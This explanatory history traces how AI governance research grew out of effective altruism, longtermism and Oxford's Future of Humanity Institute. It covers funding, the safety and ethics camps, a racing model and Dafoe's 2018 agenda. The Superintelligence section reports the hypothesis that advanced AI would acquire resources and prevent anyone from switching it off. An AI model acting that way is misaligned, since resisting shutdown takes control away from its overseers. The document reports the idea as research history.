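# How AI governance research grew out of effective altruism and longtermism

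## Effective altruism, longtermism and the two camps in AI debates

AI governance means the norms, policies, laws, processes and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence, and the study of them. A large part of the research on governing the most advanced systems began in a small network of philosophers, donors and career advisers who worried about human extinction and the far future. Its early centre was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at the University of Oxford from 2005 to 2024. The network also produced the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) in the UK and the US-focused Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Their work has since entered mainstream policy, which raises the question of how closely they are still connected to the people who work on "AI safety".

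### Effective altruism and its test for choosing problems

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good per unit of money or effort. Seventeen people involved in a new organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism, chose the name on 3 December 2011, including the philosopher William MacAskill. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, MacAskill (2019) divides the idea into an intellectual project, which uses evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to maximise the good with a given unit of resources, and a practical project, which acts on the findings. He provisionally defines "the good" as wellbeing, with everyone's counting equally. The definition includes no duty of sacrifice, which 80 per cent of the movement's leaders wanted left out in a 2015 survey. It also does not mention AI or the future. Many members work on other problems,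 and MacAskill credits the movement with protecting 6.5 million children from malaria in 2016 and sparing 360 million hens from cages.

To choose among problems, effective altruists look at importance, neglectedness and tractability. The donor organisation Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, created this test. A quantitative version appears in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from a careers-advice organisation that developed the method with FHI staff. It breaks the good that an extra dollar does into three factors:

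good done ÷ extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The terms on the right are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order, and their intermediate units cancel. Neglectedness matters because a million dollars is a large percentage increase where few others spend, and because early spenders usually take the best opportunities. 80,000 Hours compares the roughly $300 billion a year spent on global health with the under $100 million spent on fighting factory farming, and so rates factory farming as over a thousand times more neglected.

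The importance score depends on moral views. 80,000 Hours takes a longtermist perspective and gives a 1% reduction in the risk of extinction the same score as ending extreme poverty, though it warns that such comparisons are extremely uncertain. A reader with different values can use the same formula and get a different ranking.

### Longtermism, existential risk and the case for AI

Longtermism is the view that making the long-term future go better is a key moral priority of our time. It rests on three claims: future people matter, there could be vastly many of them, and what people do now can predictably affect how their lives go. MacAskill proposed the word in October 2017, twelve years after FHI was founded. Strong longtermism goes further, and *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defines it as the view that what matters most about our present actions is their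 effect on the far future.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. The definition goes back to *Existential Risks* by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded FHI. The harm must be permanent, so Bostrom counts a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style regime lasting a decade, as horrible but endurable, since humanity could eventually recover. A dictatorship that used AI to make itself permanent would count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

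Greaves and MacAskill use a short expected-value calculation, multiplying the size of a benefit by its probability, to show why someone who accepts all this would rank AI so highly. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction over the coming century, and suppose that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would avert 1% of such cases. That spending would then reduce the risk by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000, so each $100 would reduce it by one in a trillion. The value of that reduction depends on how many lives are at stake. The first three rows below use their estimates of the number of future lives, and the last applies the same arithmetic to the roughly eight billion people now alive.

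| Lives at stake | Expected lives saved per $100 |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main estimate) | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| 10¹⁸ (low estimate) | 1,000,000 |
| 10¹⁴ (no space settlement or digital minds) | 100 |
| 8 × 10⁹ (people alive today) | 0.008 |

Their benchmark is distributing antimalarial bednets, which saves a life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Even on the smallest estimate of the future's size, AI work is 4,000 times as cost-effective.

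The inputs are guesses, and Greaves and MacAskill admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence for the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. The 0.1% figure is conservative compared with the surveys they cite, in which the median AI researcher put the existential risk from human-level machine intelligence at 5%. The assumption about what $1 billion would achieve has much less support. Still, a 4,000-fold gap leaves room for large errors, so most of the philosophical dispute concerns the method. Critics doubt that anyone can foresee effects so far ahead, or that tiny probabilities of enormous benefits should govern what people do. The argument also depends on the area being neglected. In 2021 Greaves and MacAskill could name only one major foundation with a key focus on it, Open Philanthropy, which spent under $30 million a year. They were unsure whether strong longtermism would still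 hold in a world that already spent a tenth of its income on such causes.

### Working on AI catastrophe for people alive today

The last row of the table falls short of bednets by a factor of three. That does not settle the matter for someone who cares only about people alive today, because the estimate of what money can achieve was deliberately low. In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, a 2022 discussion on the effective altruism forum, one contributor supposed that $10 billion might cut existential risk by a full percentage point, which is a hundred times more per dollar. Saving a present life would then cost a twentieth of what it costs through the best charities. The next percentage point might cost $100 billion or more, which would remove most of that advantage. On these estimates, reducing existential risk is a contender for the best use of money, but it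 is not clearly the best unless future people are given moderate weight.

Governments can justify a policy more easily, since they need only show that it is worth its cost to their own citizens. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley combine published estimates of the risks over the next hundred years: 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade. If such an event killed at least five billion of the world's nine billion people, the average American's chance of dying in one within ten years would be about 1%, some ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. The AI estimate is the largest and, by their own account, the most speculative. They conclude that governments should do much more even if future generations do not matter,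 and they advise longtermists to argue for policy on that basis.

The blogger Scott Alexander had given similar advice about public language in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022). He preferred to tell non-philosophers that AI might kill them and everyone they know, without first asking them to accept a theory about the year 30,000. MacAskill replied below the post that a movement should be wary of promoting means instead of its goals, because people drawn in by the danger alone might push for faster AI once they judged the danger small. A later think-tank report that mentions only near-term deaths could therefore come from a convinced longtermist or from someone who has never heard of longtermism.

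### Governance and technical work

Greaves and MacAskill separate two strands of work on the risks of very advanced AI. Technical safety research aims to make AI systems do what their makers intend, a problem called alignment. This research includes interpretability, the study of how a model turns its inputs into outputs, and methods for supervising systems with more knowledge than their supervisors. Policy work aims at cooperation between countries and companies, and Greaves and MacAskill list GovAI among their examples. A governance researcher might design a licensing scheme for models above some threshold of computing power, or work out who should audit a developer and what should happen if it fails. Both strands involve tests for dangerous capabilities, which engineers build and regulators may come to rely on.

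Longtermist AI governance is the part of this policy work that people do because of AI's effects on the very long-term future. Because the definition depends on motive, two researchers can draft the same licensing scheme while only one of them is doing longtermist AI governance.

### The safety camp and the ethics camp

The safety camp is the usual name for the researchers, funders and organisations concerned with catastrophic or existential risk from advanced AI. According to Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) in *Studying People to Study AI*, the field formed in the mid-2010s, worked first on alignment, and had intellectual roots that included the writings of Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Its members are popularly thought to care mainly about extinction, see the problem as technical, believe the excitement about AI is justified and be motivated by effective altruism. Critics have objected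 that ties to effective altruism, longtermism and rationalism, a related movement devoted to better reasoning, made the field uniform in outlook and shut out other voices. Bo and colleagues say the field has since widened to include technical work on governance and the safety of whole systems.

Observers use the term "ethics camp" for researchers and advocates concerned with AI's present harms, such as discrimination, surveillance and concentrated corporate power. The camp grew out of earlier research on how algorithms affect society, and gained momentum when systems already in use caused documented harms. Its members focus on the experience of affected communities and meet at conferences such as FAccT, which covers fairness, accountability and transparency. The stereotypical member traces AI's harms to social inequality, dismisses excitement about AI as hype, holds developers responsible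 and rejects longtermism. The dispute between the two camps became prominent in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Over 30,000 people signed it, but other researchers who study AI's social risks objected that it prioritised speculative dangers over harms the industry was already causing.

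Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, argue that the labels mislead. "Near-term" harms such as bias will persist for the foreseeable future, while failures to control AI, supposedly a "long-term" matter, may do serious damage within a decade. Longtermism is itself a position in ethics, and a biased policing tool is a safety problem for the people it endangers. Many participants also fit neither camp, including security professionals, open-source developers and people who want AI to advance faster. Bristow and colleagues accept that some differences are real. The deepest may be how likely each side thinks it is that autonomous systems will be beyond human control. They also contrast the broadly utilitarian values of safety research with the priority that ethics research gives to the disadvantaged.

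Bristow and colleagues argue more convincingly against the stereotypes than against the existence of two communities. Literature reviews find that safety and ethics research have developed largely in parallel, and Bristow and colleagues considered the topic so sensitive that they withheld some references and thanked nobody by name. Governance specialists fit the division especially badly. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 experts and grouped them by main research area into technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative groups, with 25 in governance.

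There is also a dispute over what "AI safety" should mean. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) compares three conceptions. The broad one, which the paper defends, counts any research that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. The second limits the field to catastrophic risks, chiefly from future systems, and the paper finds that researchers often work with this conception even when they profess the broad one. The third treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. Research on algorithmic bias therefore counts as AI safety on the broad conception but not on the catastrophic one, and a proposal to license models by their computing power does not count on the engineering one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini choose the broad conception partly because it explains what unites existing research, and partly because they expect it to reduce more harm by bringing more kinds of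 expert into policy discussions.

That is an argument about how people ought to use a term, so it isn't evidence of who works with whom or who funds them. An institute could adopt the broad conception and add a project on discrimination without losing any of its donors or colleagues in the safety camp.

### Five signs of belonging

Whether someone belongs to a camp therefore depends on several facts, which can point to different answers. *Motive* is the reason someone does the work, such as concern for the far future or for the safety of people now living. It is closest to what "longtermist" means but hardest to observe, so founding documents and candid interviews are often the best evidence. *Self-description* is how a person or organisation publicly identifies. It is easy to find on a website but also easy to change, and people have a reason to change it when a label becomes embarrassing.

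*Funding* is better documented. A grant shows that the donor thought the work useful, but not that the recipient shares the donor's philosophy. Its value as evidence of shared views depends largely on whether the recipient could survive without it. *Careers and working ties* cover where people trained, whom they hire and write with, and where their staff go next. These change slowly and are hard to fake, though a CV can also reflect loyalties the person no longer holds.

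*Policy positions* are the laws and rules that someone supports. Bristow and colleagues find that both camps back many of the same proposals, so a position is evidence of allegiance only where the camps tend to disagree, as they may over whether the open release of powerful models is a serious danger.

Maria Keller is an invented researcher at a think tank in Brussels. She moved into AI policy after reading Bostrom and still thinks mostly about the far future, so her motive places her in the longtermist part of the safety camp. She calls herself a technology policy analyst and uses neither camp's name. Open Philanthropy pays half her salary and a national research council pays the other half. She began her career at a civil-rights organisation, and nearly all her co-authors study discrimination, so her career and collaborations place her in the ethics camp. She campaigns for independent audits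 and compulsory incident reports, which people in either camp could support. A journalist who looked up her grants would find a link to the safety camp, and a colleague who read her publications would take her for an ethics researcher, but neither would learn why she does the work without asking her.

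## 2005 to 2016: Oxford researchers turn to the risks of AI

### James Martin's money and the ethics of human enhancement

The Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2005, before effective altruism had a name. Nick Bostrom, its founding director, had studied physics and computational neuroscience as well as philosophy. Its funding came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur and futurist who gave the University of Oxford more than £70 million that year, then the largest donation in its history. According to the journalist Tom Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, Bostrom learned of Martin's plan from Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement, and asked the university's development office for a share of the money. His share was enough to fund a few researchers for three years.

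Martin thought the present century would be "make or break" for civilisation. Bostrom was a transhumanist, meaning he wanted to use technology to radically improve human biology and lifespans. He had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist and one of his earliest hires, belonged to the same online transhumanist group as Bostrom. The institute said on its first website that it would study humanity's long-term prospects and how new technologies might change human beings.

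The first major project, ENHANCE, ran from 2006 to 2008 with European Union funding. The Oxford team studied the ethics of improving people's mental abilities. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that staff produced what the grant required while protecting time for the questions they cared about more. They wrote 40 journal papers and five books in about twenty months, some of them mainly to satisfy funders. The institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Outside faculty sat on the panels that appointed them, so candidates needed work that other academics would recognise. Sandberg, who stayed until the institute closed in 2024, warns that his history is neither complete nor unbiased.

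Concern for the very long term was present from the beginning. In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom started from the utilitarian idea that more happy lives make a better world. The resources of space could support enormous numbers of such lives, so every delay in settling it wastes some of them. Bostrom quoted an estimate of at least 10⁴⁶ potential lives lost per century of delay in our own supercluster of galaxies. Despite these losses, he concluded that a utilitarian should care much more about reducing the risk of extinction than about developing technology quickly, because a delay loses only a small part of the future and extinction loses all of it. Greaves and MacAskill, who cite the paper, later developed this reasoning into strong longtermism.

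### Catastrophic risk and the turn to AI

In 2008 FHI held a conference on global catastrophic risks, which include worldwide disasters short of extinction. The same year Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of essays on asteroid impacts, nuclear war, totalitarianism, advanced nanotechnology and other threats. People had studied most of these separately, and Sandberg regards the conference as a milestone in turning them into one academic field. AI was only one topic among several. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI with no university post, spoke at the conference and contributed a chapter to the book. FHI had already helped create an audience for such ideas outside universities by starting a group blog, Overcoming Bias, in 2006. The rationalist forum LessWrong later grew out of the blog.

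By 2010 the work on enhancement was ending. The academic debate had settled into fixed positions, and FHI's researchers expected enhancement technology to matter less in the coming years than catastrophic risks or AI. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew until it became the whole book. Participants received an early manuscript in January 2011 at the Winter Intelligence Conference, the institute's first conference on AI. Demis Hassabis, whose company DeepMind was new, spoke there. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

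Bostrom published the book as *Superintelligence* in 2014. It concerns machines far more capable than people, and much of its case for worry rests on two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a very clever system need not have good aims. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that systems with quite different goals would have reason to take some of the same steps, such as acquiring resources and preventing anyone from switching them off. In Bostrom's best-known illustration, a system has the task of increasing a paperclip factory's output. If it could keep improving itself, it might, even with no hostility to humans, turn the earth and then parts of space into more paperclip factories. Bostrom argued that developers therefore need a way to control such a system before they build one.

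The argument does not specify when such systems will arrive, and FHI's surveys of experts found little agreement about that. It also assumes that advanced AI will pursue goals of its own. Eric Drexler, an engineer who joined FHI in 2011, later argued that companies would have little need for such systems and could get most of the benefits from a collection of specialised services.

The book became a bestseller. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it, and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, called it the best thing he had seen on AI risk. AI researchers were harder to convince, and some doubted that there was any real science in AI safety. FHI's staff responded by publishing at AI conferences. In a 2016 paper, Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind proposed a way for people to interrupt certain learning systems repeatedly without the systems learning from the interruptions.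 By then researchers from FHI and DeepMind were meeting every week, according to FHI's *Annual Review 2016*.

### Effective altruists at the institute

Toby Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher, was one of Bostrom's early hires and a co-founder of effective altruism. After reading Peter Singer's argument that anyone who would ruin a coat to rescue a drowning child should also give up the price of the coat to save a child far away, Ord pledged to give away all his income above a modest allowance. In 2009 he met William MacAskill, then a graduate student named Will Crouch, and they talked for five hours about how much people should give and where. MacAskill then helped Ord found Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their earnings to charities they judge effective.

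Ord's early work in this area was about poverty. In one paper, he showed that health programmes in poor countries differ so much in cost-effectiveness that choosing badly can lose 99% of the good the money could have done. His case for effective altruism therefore did not depend on the far future, even though he worked at FHI. The movement turned towards existential risk later, and Sandberg credits FHI with supplying many of the ideas.

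Effective altruism also influenced FHI. In 2016 FHI described its subjects as questions that were critically important for humanity's future, unduly neglected, and open to some useful new insight. These are close to effective altruism's criteria of importance, neglectedness and tractability. Bostrom had already described an agenda of questions that were "amenable to analysis" and likely to bring the greatest payoff in April 2006, so FHI may not have taken its criteria from effective altruism. But Sandberg says that effective altruism led FHI to favour topics where its work would make the most difference.

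FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism also jointly set up the Global Priorities Project to study how governments should set priorities and handle unprecedented technological risks. In 2016 the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt of FHI gave evidence to the House of Commons science committee. The committee cited the project's written submission when it recommended a standing commission on AI, and in January 2017 the government announced it would create one. The project also held a workshop on governing existential risks with Finland's foreign ministry. In the same year FHI recruited MacAskill and Hilary Greaves to set up a research centre on effective altruism at Oxford. In 2021 FHI moved into the same building as the Centre for Effective Altruism.

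By 2016, FHI and effective altruism shared several people and a policy project. But not everyone at FHI was an effective altruist. Bostrom and Sandberg had come from transhumanism, and the institute had begun work on catastrophic risk before MacAskill and Ord met.

### A sister centre in Cambridge

In the summer of 2011 the philosopher Huw Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Price (2013) recalled in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* that Tallinn put the chance of dying in an accident involving AI as high as that of dying from heart disease or cancer. In 2012 Price and Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, who had written *Our Final Century*, a book on the dangers of the 21st century.

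FHI helped the Cambridge centre from the start, and FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became the centre's founding executive director. Sandberg describes the two as sibling institutes that share an interest in existential risk but approach it differently. Researchers at the Cambridge centre then developed a proposal for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which won £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust in December 2015. The new centre was a collaboration between Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley, and Bostrom led the Oxford part. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) opened the announcement by praising a new guide to careers in AI risk research from 80,000 Hours, the effective altruist careers organisation. The Leverhulme Trust, by contrast, funds academic research in general, and its grant was several times larger than anything FHI had received by then.

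### Who paid for FHI before Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy later became FHI's most important funder, but it made its first major grant to the institute only in 2017. According to Sandberg, FHI's funding from 2005 to 2016 divided as follows:

| Source | Share of funding, 2005 to 2016 |
|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School (Martin's foundation within the university) | 60% |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 20% |
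| Private donors | 20% |

The Martin School gave £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 and another £1.2 million for research on future technology between 2012 and 2014. Amlin gave £0.9 million from 2013 to 2016. With private gifts included, Sandberg's list totals a little over £4 million in eleven years. It leaves out the European money for ENHANCE and the grants FHI won from the Future of Life Institute in 2015, so the percentages cover only FHI's main backers.

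Amlin wanted to know whether insurers were exposed to a common failure, since many of them relied on the same few mathematical models of catastrophes and an error in one model could hurt them all at once. The joint project produced a scoring system for this risk in 2015. Sandberg calls the work useful but not a natural fit, and Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes the insurance research as an obligation that came with the money. We can therefore infer almost nothing about the philosophy of FHI's researchers from this funding, though it made up a fifth of the institute's income.

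The early funding is also evidence that effective altruist donors did not create the institute. When FHI published its book on catastrophic risks and turned to AI, it relied mainly on money from a technology philanthropist who had no evident connection to the movement. Some private donors may have been effective altruists, but they gave little in total.

This began to change after *Superintelligence*. In 2015, FHI's researchers won $1.8 million in the Future of Life Institute's first grant round, which Musk and Open Philanthropy financed. Some of Open Philanthropy's money may therefore have reached FHI two years before Open Philanthropy's first major direct grant to it. In 2016 a donor named Luke Ding offered to pay MacAskill's full salary for five years, and Greaves's for four if no other funding appeared. FHI raised £1.4 million in new pledges that year and grew by a third, to about 24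 people including associates and support staff.

### Racing to the Precipice

FHI's first formal result on AI governance concerned competition. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams that are trying to build the first very powerful AI, when each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Three quantities describe the race:

- **Capability (c)** is a team's skill at building AI. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely.
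- **Safety level (s)** is a team's choice, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- **Enmity (e)** measures how much a team minds losing. Its own success is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e. With e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and with e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

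Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. They do this for three cases, in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's.

The last case is the easiest to follow. Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by d in capability and chooses safety s. To overtake, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − d. It would then win and succeed with a probability of about s − d, so overtaking is worth s − d to it. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, and that success is worth 1 − e to the second team, so staying behind is worth s(1 − e). The second team has no reason to overtake as long as

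s − d ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ d/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of s = d/e, its lead divided by the enmity. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the leader takes full precautions whenever its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 ÷ 1 = 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If it chose 0.4, the second team could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.1. The second team would then have only a nearly 10% chance of success, but it would prefer this to a rival's victory, which it values at zero.

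If enmity is halved to 0.5 and the teams' technical skill stays the same, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The second team could still overtake by lowering its safety level to 0.3, and winning that way would be worth 0.3 to it. But letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, which is also 0.3, so the second team gains nothing by lowering its safety level. Once enmity falls to 0.3, again with no change in skill, the leader takes every precaution.

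When teams do not know every team's capability, µ matters as well. If µ is large, capability decides most races and a team gains little by skimping on safety. If n teams know nothing about any team's capability, including their own, they all choose the same safety level, µ/(en), again with a maximum of 1. If each team knows only its own capability, c, it chooses c/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take greater risks. The table applies the paper's formulas to races with µ = 2, where the possible spread in capability is twice what a team can gain by abandoning all precautions.

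| Teams and enmity | Chance of disaster if teams know no capabilities | If they know only their own | If they know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Extra teams and greater enmity make these races more dangerous, and so, more surprisingly, does information. A team that knows nothing has to set its precautions for an average race, but a leader that can see a rival close behind knows it must cut precautions to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers in 2013 were close to the case with no information, because they knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. But when enmity is low and capability matters little relative to risk-taking, a race in which everyone's capability is public can be safer than one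 in which teams know only their own. And if teams know only their own capability and it matters a great deal, adding teams can reduce the risk, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win.

Armstrong and colleagues use their formulas to suggest building trust between countries and groups, merging projects, and steering research towards methods where taking risks brings little advantage. They also suggest agreements that would let teams take more precautions than competition alone would allow. They are less confident about controlling information, partly because secrecy might make a race safer but could also make it harder to build trust.

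The model is very simple, and its percentages are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that it gives every team the same enmity, leaves out uncertainty about how safe a project is, and covers only the equilibrium, not how the race develops. It also includes no government that could inspect or punish a team, and it does not count the harm a disaster would do to people outside the race. Precautions always slow a team down in the model, although in practice a more reliable system might also sell better. The race ends with the first AI, so a team that comes second cannot catch up. In an early draft from 2016, Ord suggested that rational competitors might have strong incentives to avoid such races.

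### From safe designs to governance

In July 2015 FHI and the Cambridge centre won about £1 million, or $1.5 million, for a joint Strategic AI Research Centre under Bostrom and Ó hÉigeartaigh, which began work in 2016. It was the largest award in the Future of Life Institute's programme, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015). The applicants wanted to work on policy early because rules for earlier technologies, such as nuclear fission, had often come only after people were using them, according to the project summary reproduced in Kumar's *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (2016). They argued that safety strategies for superintelligence might take decades to put in place, so governments and companies would need them before the technology existed. They also worried that irresponsible governments and other "bad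 actors" might misuse a system that worked as its designers intended.

The new centre hired Miles Brundage as a policy researcher. Bostrom wrote about whether developers should share their research openly, and Ord drew lessons for AI from the development of the atomic bomb. Carrick Flynn, a Yale law graduate who had started at FHI as a volunteer doing office chores, set up a research group on the global politics of AI with Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale. By the end of 2016 the group had eleven research members and more than thirty volunteers.

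These researchers had come to think that a technical solution to AI safety might not be enough, and Sandberg describes safe development and deployment as an entirely separate set of problems. Somebody could work out how to build a safe system and still be unable to make every developer use the method. The racing model shows how this could happen. Every team in it can choose a safety level of 1, so each already knows how to build a safe AI, but a leader with a hostile rival close behind still cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Better engineering would help if it let teams take precautions without losing as much speed, but they would also need a reason to trust each other or an authority that could hold them to the same rules. FHI made governance a main subject alongside technical safety, and Dafoe joined in 2017 to establish its Governance of AI Program.

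## 2016 to 2020: a governance programme, a research agenda and a large donor

### One group under three names

GovAI has three possible founding dates because the group changed its name twice. Flynn and Dafoe's group at Yale began in 2016 as the Global Politics of AI Research Group. In 2017 Dafoe established the Governance of AI Program at FHI. In 2018 he founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, still within FHI, to succeed both earlier groups, and GovAI gives that year as its founding date. The names overlapped for a while. Dafoe's research agenda of August 2018 has the centre's name on its cover but credits contributors from the programme, and a University of Oxford profile of Dafoe uses "GovAI" as the programme's abbreviation. The centre left the university in 2021.

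Dafoe had studied why great powers go to war and whether democracies avoid fighting each other, so he approached AI as a possible cause of war as well as an engineering problem. Sandberg names Flynn, Ben Garfinkel, Jade Leung, Baobao Zhang and Roxanne Heston among the people at the Oxford programme's launch. Zhang, a political scientist, worked with Dafoe on a survey of AI researchers. Garfinkel wrote about cryptography and about whether new technologies favour attackers or defenders. In the Oxford profile, Dafoe says the programme brought together political scientists, philosophers, physicists, engineers and lawyers.

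### The 2018 research agenda

These researchers had no established field to join, so Dafoe wrote a long list of questions for a new one. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) asks readers to suppose that a year from now a leading laboratory sees a breakthrough coming. With a big push, the laboratory could have superhuman abilities in areas such as hacking, persuasion or strategy within six to 24 months. In this scenario, nobody knows which abilities will come first, how to make the systems safe or what plan for using them would benefit the world. For Dafoe, AI governance means preparing for that situation and for the other high-stakes effects of advanced AI.

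Dafoe divides the field into the technical landscape, AI politics and ideal governance. In an analogy with building a city, he compares the first to knowing the price and strength of steel, the second to understanding what developers, residents and businesses want, and the third to drawing a plan that they could all accept.

Questions about the technical landscape concern what AI will be able to do, and when. Dafoe first asked whether progress might come suddenly and across many tasks at once. That could happen if many tasks depend on one common ability, if AI speeds up AI research, or if someone finds a much better algorithm when many computers are already available to run it. There would then be little point in predicting the order in which abilities will appear. Dafoe also wanted researchers to measure the computing power, talent, data and money that each country and company puts into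 AI, and to make forecasts that others could later check. He cited an estimate that the computing power behind the leading systems was doubling every 3.5 months.

The cost of safety affects how much governance the world needs. In Dafoe's account, optimists think developers can prevent a catastrophe for 1% to 10% of the cost of developing a system. A middle group puts the figure at 10% to 100%. Pessimists put it above 100% and compare the task to a moon landing without a single test launch. Ordinary commercial incentives and regulation may be enough if safety is cheap, but governments may need much more drastic arrangements if it is expensive and a small lead over competitors brings a large reward.

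AI politics covers what governments, companies and the public want and how they might conflict. Within countries, Dafoe asks whether surveillance, automated persuasion and autonomous weapons would strengthen dictators. Rulers have usually needed willing soldiers to put down a revolt, and autonomous weapons could remove that check. He also asks how far automation will increase inequality, and what event might suddenly change public opinion about AI, as the launch of Sputnik changed American opinion about Soviet technology. His economic questions about relations between countries include whether governments will protect national AI companies and whether they will cut taxes to keep them.

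Dafoe thought international security might matter most. In FHI's racing model, a leader takes more risks when its lead is small. Dafoe asked whether this holds in general and cited another model in which competition is most intense when the racers are far apart. He also considered what would make an agreement to avoid a race possible. An AI agreement looked unpromising in several ways. It was unclear what a treaty should require, compliance was hard to check, and a country that kept its word could lose badly if its rival cheated. But both sides might come to see the danger as enormous, and in 2018 China and the West had a fairly cooperative relationship by the standards of earlier arms races.

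Dafoe sketches four international bodies that could help, each more powerful than the one before:

- a safety agency that writes common standards
- a body that also inspects countries and rules on violations, so that other states can impose sanctions, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology
- a body strong enough to enforce the rules itself
- an authority that develops the most dangerous AI itself and has a monopoly on it.

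Research on ideal governance is about what people would build if they could cooperate well enough, and Dafoe calls it the least developed part of the agenda. It includes finding values that different publics share and designing institutions that powerful states would accept. The main difficulty is a conflict between security and autonomy. Stopping every dangerous project might require central control of AI development or extensive surveillance, but a body with those powers could itself become tyrannical. Dafoe wanted to start early because people may agree to share future wealth while nobody knows who will own it, and be much less willing once somebody does. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), he added policy as a fourth part of the field, to turn long-term goals into near-term actions.

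### How longtermist the agenda was

Dafoe names four sources of catastrophe. AI could make totalitarian rule permanent, or it could lead to war between great powers, possibly with nuclear weapons. Superhuman systems whose goals differ from ours could cause human extinction. Even if people avoid all of these, competition could force everyone to keep giving up what they value to match their rivals, which Dafoe calls value erosion. He writes that these harms "will spill across borders and generations".

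Dafoe explains in the preface that the agenda concentrates on extreme risks because its readers include "many in the Effective Altruism community". He adds that this does not imply such risks are likely or the most important. He advises researchers to choose questions that are important, tractable and neglected, which are effective altruism's criteria, but also to consider what they are good at and interested in. The people he thanks for comments include Bostrom, Ord and Shulman, and Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. The agenda's intended readers, its way of setting priorities and these working ties all place the programme within longtermist AI governance.

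The agenda's case for urgency does not require longtermism. Dafoe cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave about a 10% chance that AI would outperform humans at every task within a decade, and about 25% within two, though he warns that such forecasts are not especially reliable. A war or human extinction on that timescale would kill people who are alive now, so someone who gave future generations no weight could still want answers to almost every question in the agenda.

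Dafoe also chose his main term, "transformative AI", to connect the programme with a wider public. Open Philanthropy had used it for AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Dafoe's agenda set a lower threshold, AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power. He wanted his colleagues to learn from the many people who studied less extreme effects and to contribute to their discussions, but he acknowledged that the broader definition might distract his colleagues from the most important effects. By early 2019, GovAI's *About us* page had returned to the comparison with the industrial revolution. It also listed work on "more immediate policy issues", such as malicious use and China's AI strategy.

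### Dafoe's theory of how research has effects

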